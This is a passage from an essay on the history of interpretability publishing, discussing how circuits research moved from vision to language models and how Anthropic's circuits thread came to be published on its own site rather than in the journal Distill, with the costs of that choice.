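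Circuits research also moved from vision to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that at ICML in 2020, papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the main language conferences by more than three to one. Circuits research was new to people who studied vision networks, who usually highlighted the pixels that mattered most, but it had close predecessors in language research. The quarrel over reinvented methods therefore comes mainly from the move to language, and would probably have happened even if the first transformer papers had appeared in Distill. An editor there could have picked a reviewer who knew the older work, but only if the authors had submitted the papers as ordinary articles rather than as part of another thread.

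The switch to language models is also why so much of the evidence is now private. In 2020, anyone could download a famous vision network for free. Anthropic wants to understand its own commercial models and does not release their weights. Distill could have required authors to include results on an open model, but it did not.

Finally, the field grew as language models became famous, charities gave millions of dollars for interpretability research, and students began to look for supervisors in it. That growth brought more readers, more replications and the new workshops. The seven replications of the superposition paper should not count as a benefit of leaving Distill, because far fewer people could have done them in 2020.

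The hiatus was a direct cause of the team's choice of venue, since the team said it would otherwise have submitted to Distill. The missing DOIs, weaker preservation and lack of a standard licence follow from that choice, as does the loss of an outside editor who could have arranged a published argument between the team and its critics. None of these problems would be expensive to fix. Anthropic could register DOIs, license its articles for reuse and deposit copies with an archive without giving up any control over what it publishes. Having someone independent choose the commentators would be harder, but it would address the main objection to the comments.

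It is less clear how long the team would have stayed with Distill. Olah and Carter would have been sending their employer's research to a journal they had founded, and complaints about editor articles would have grown. The volume would also have been a problem, since the thread's 54 items outnumber the 41 articles Distill ever published, and its editors were already exhausted. By 2024, when updates were coming out almost every month, the team would probably have wanted its own site even if the journal had still been open.
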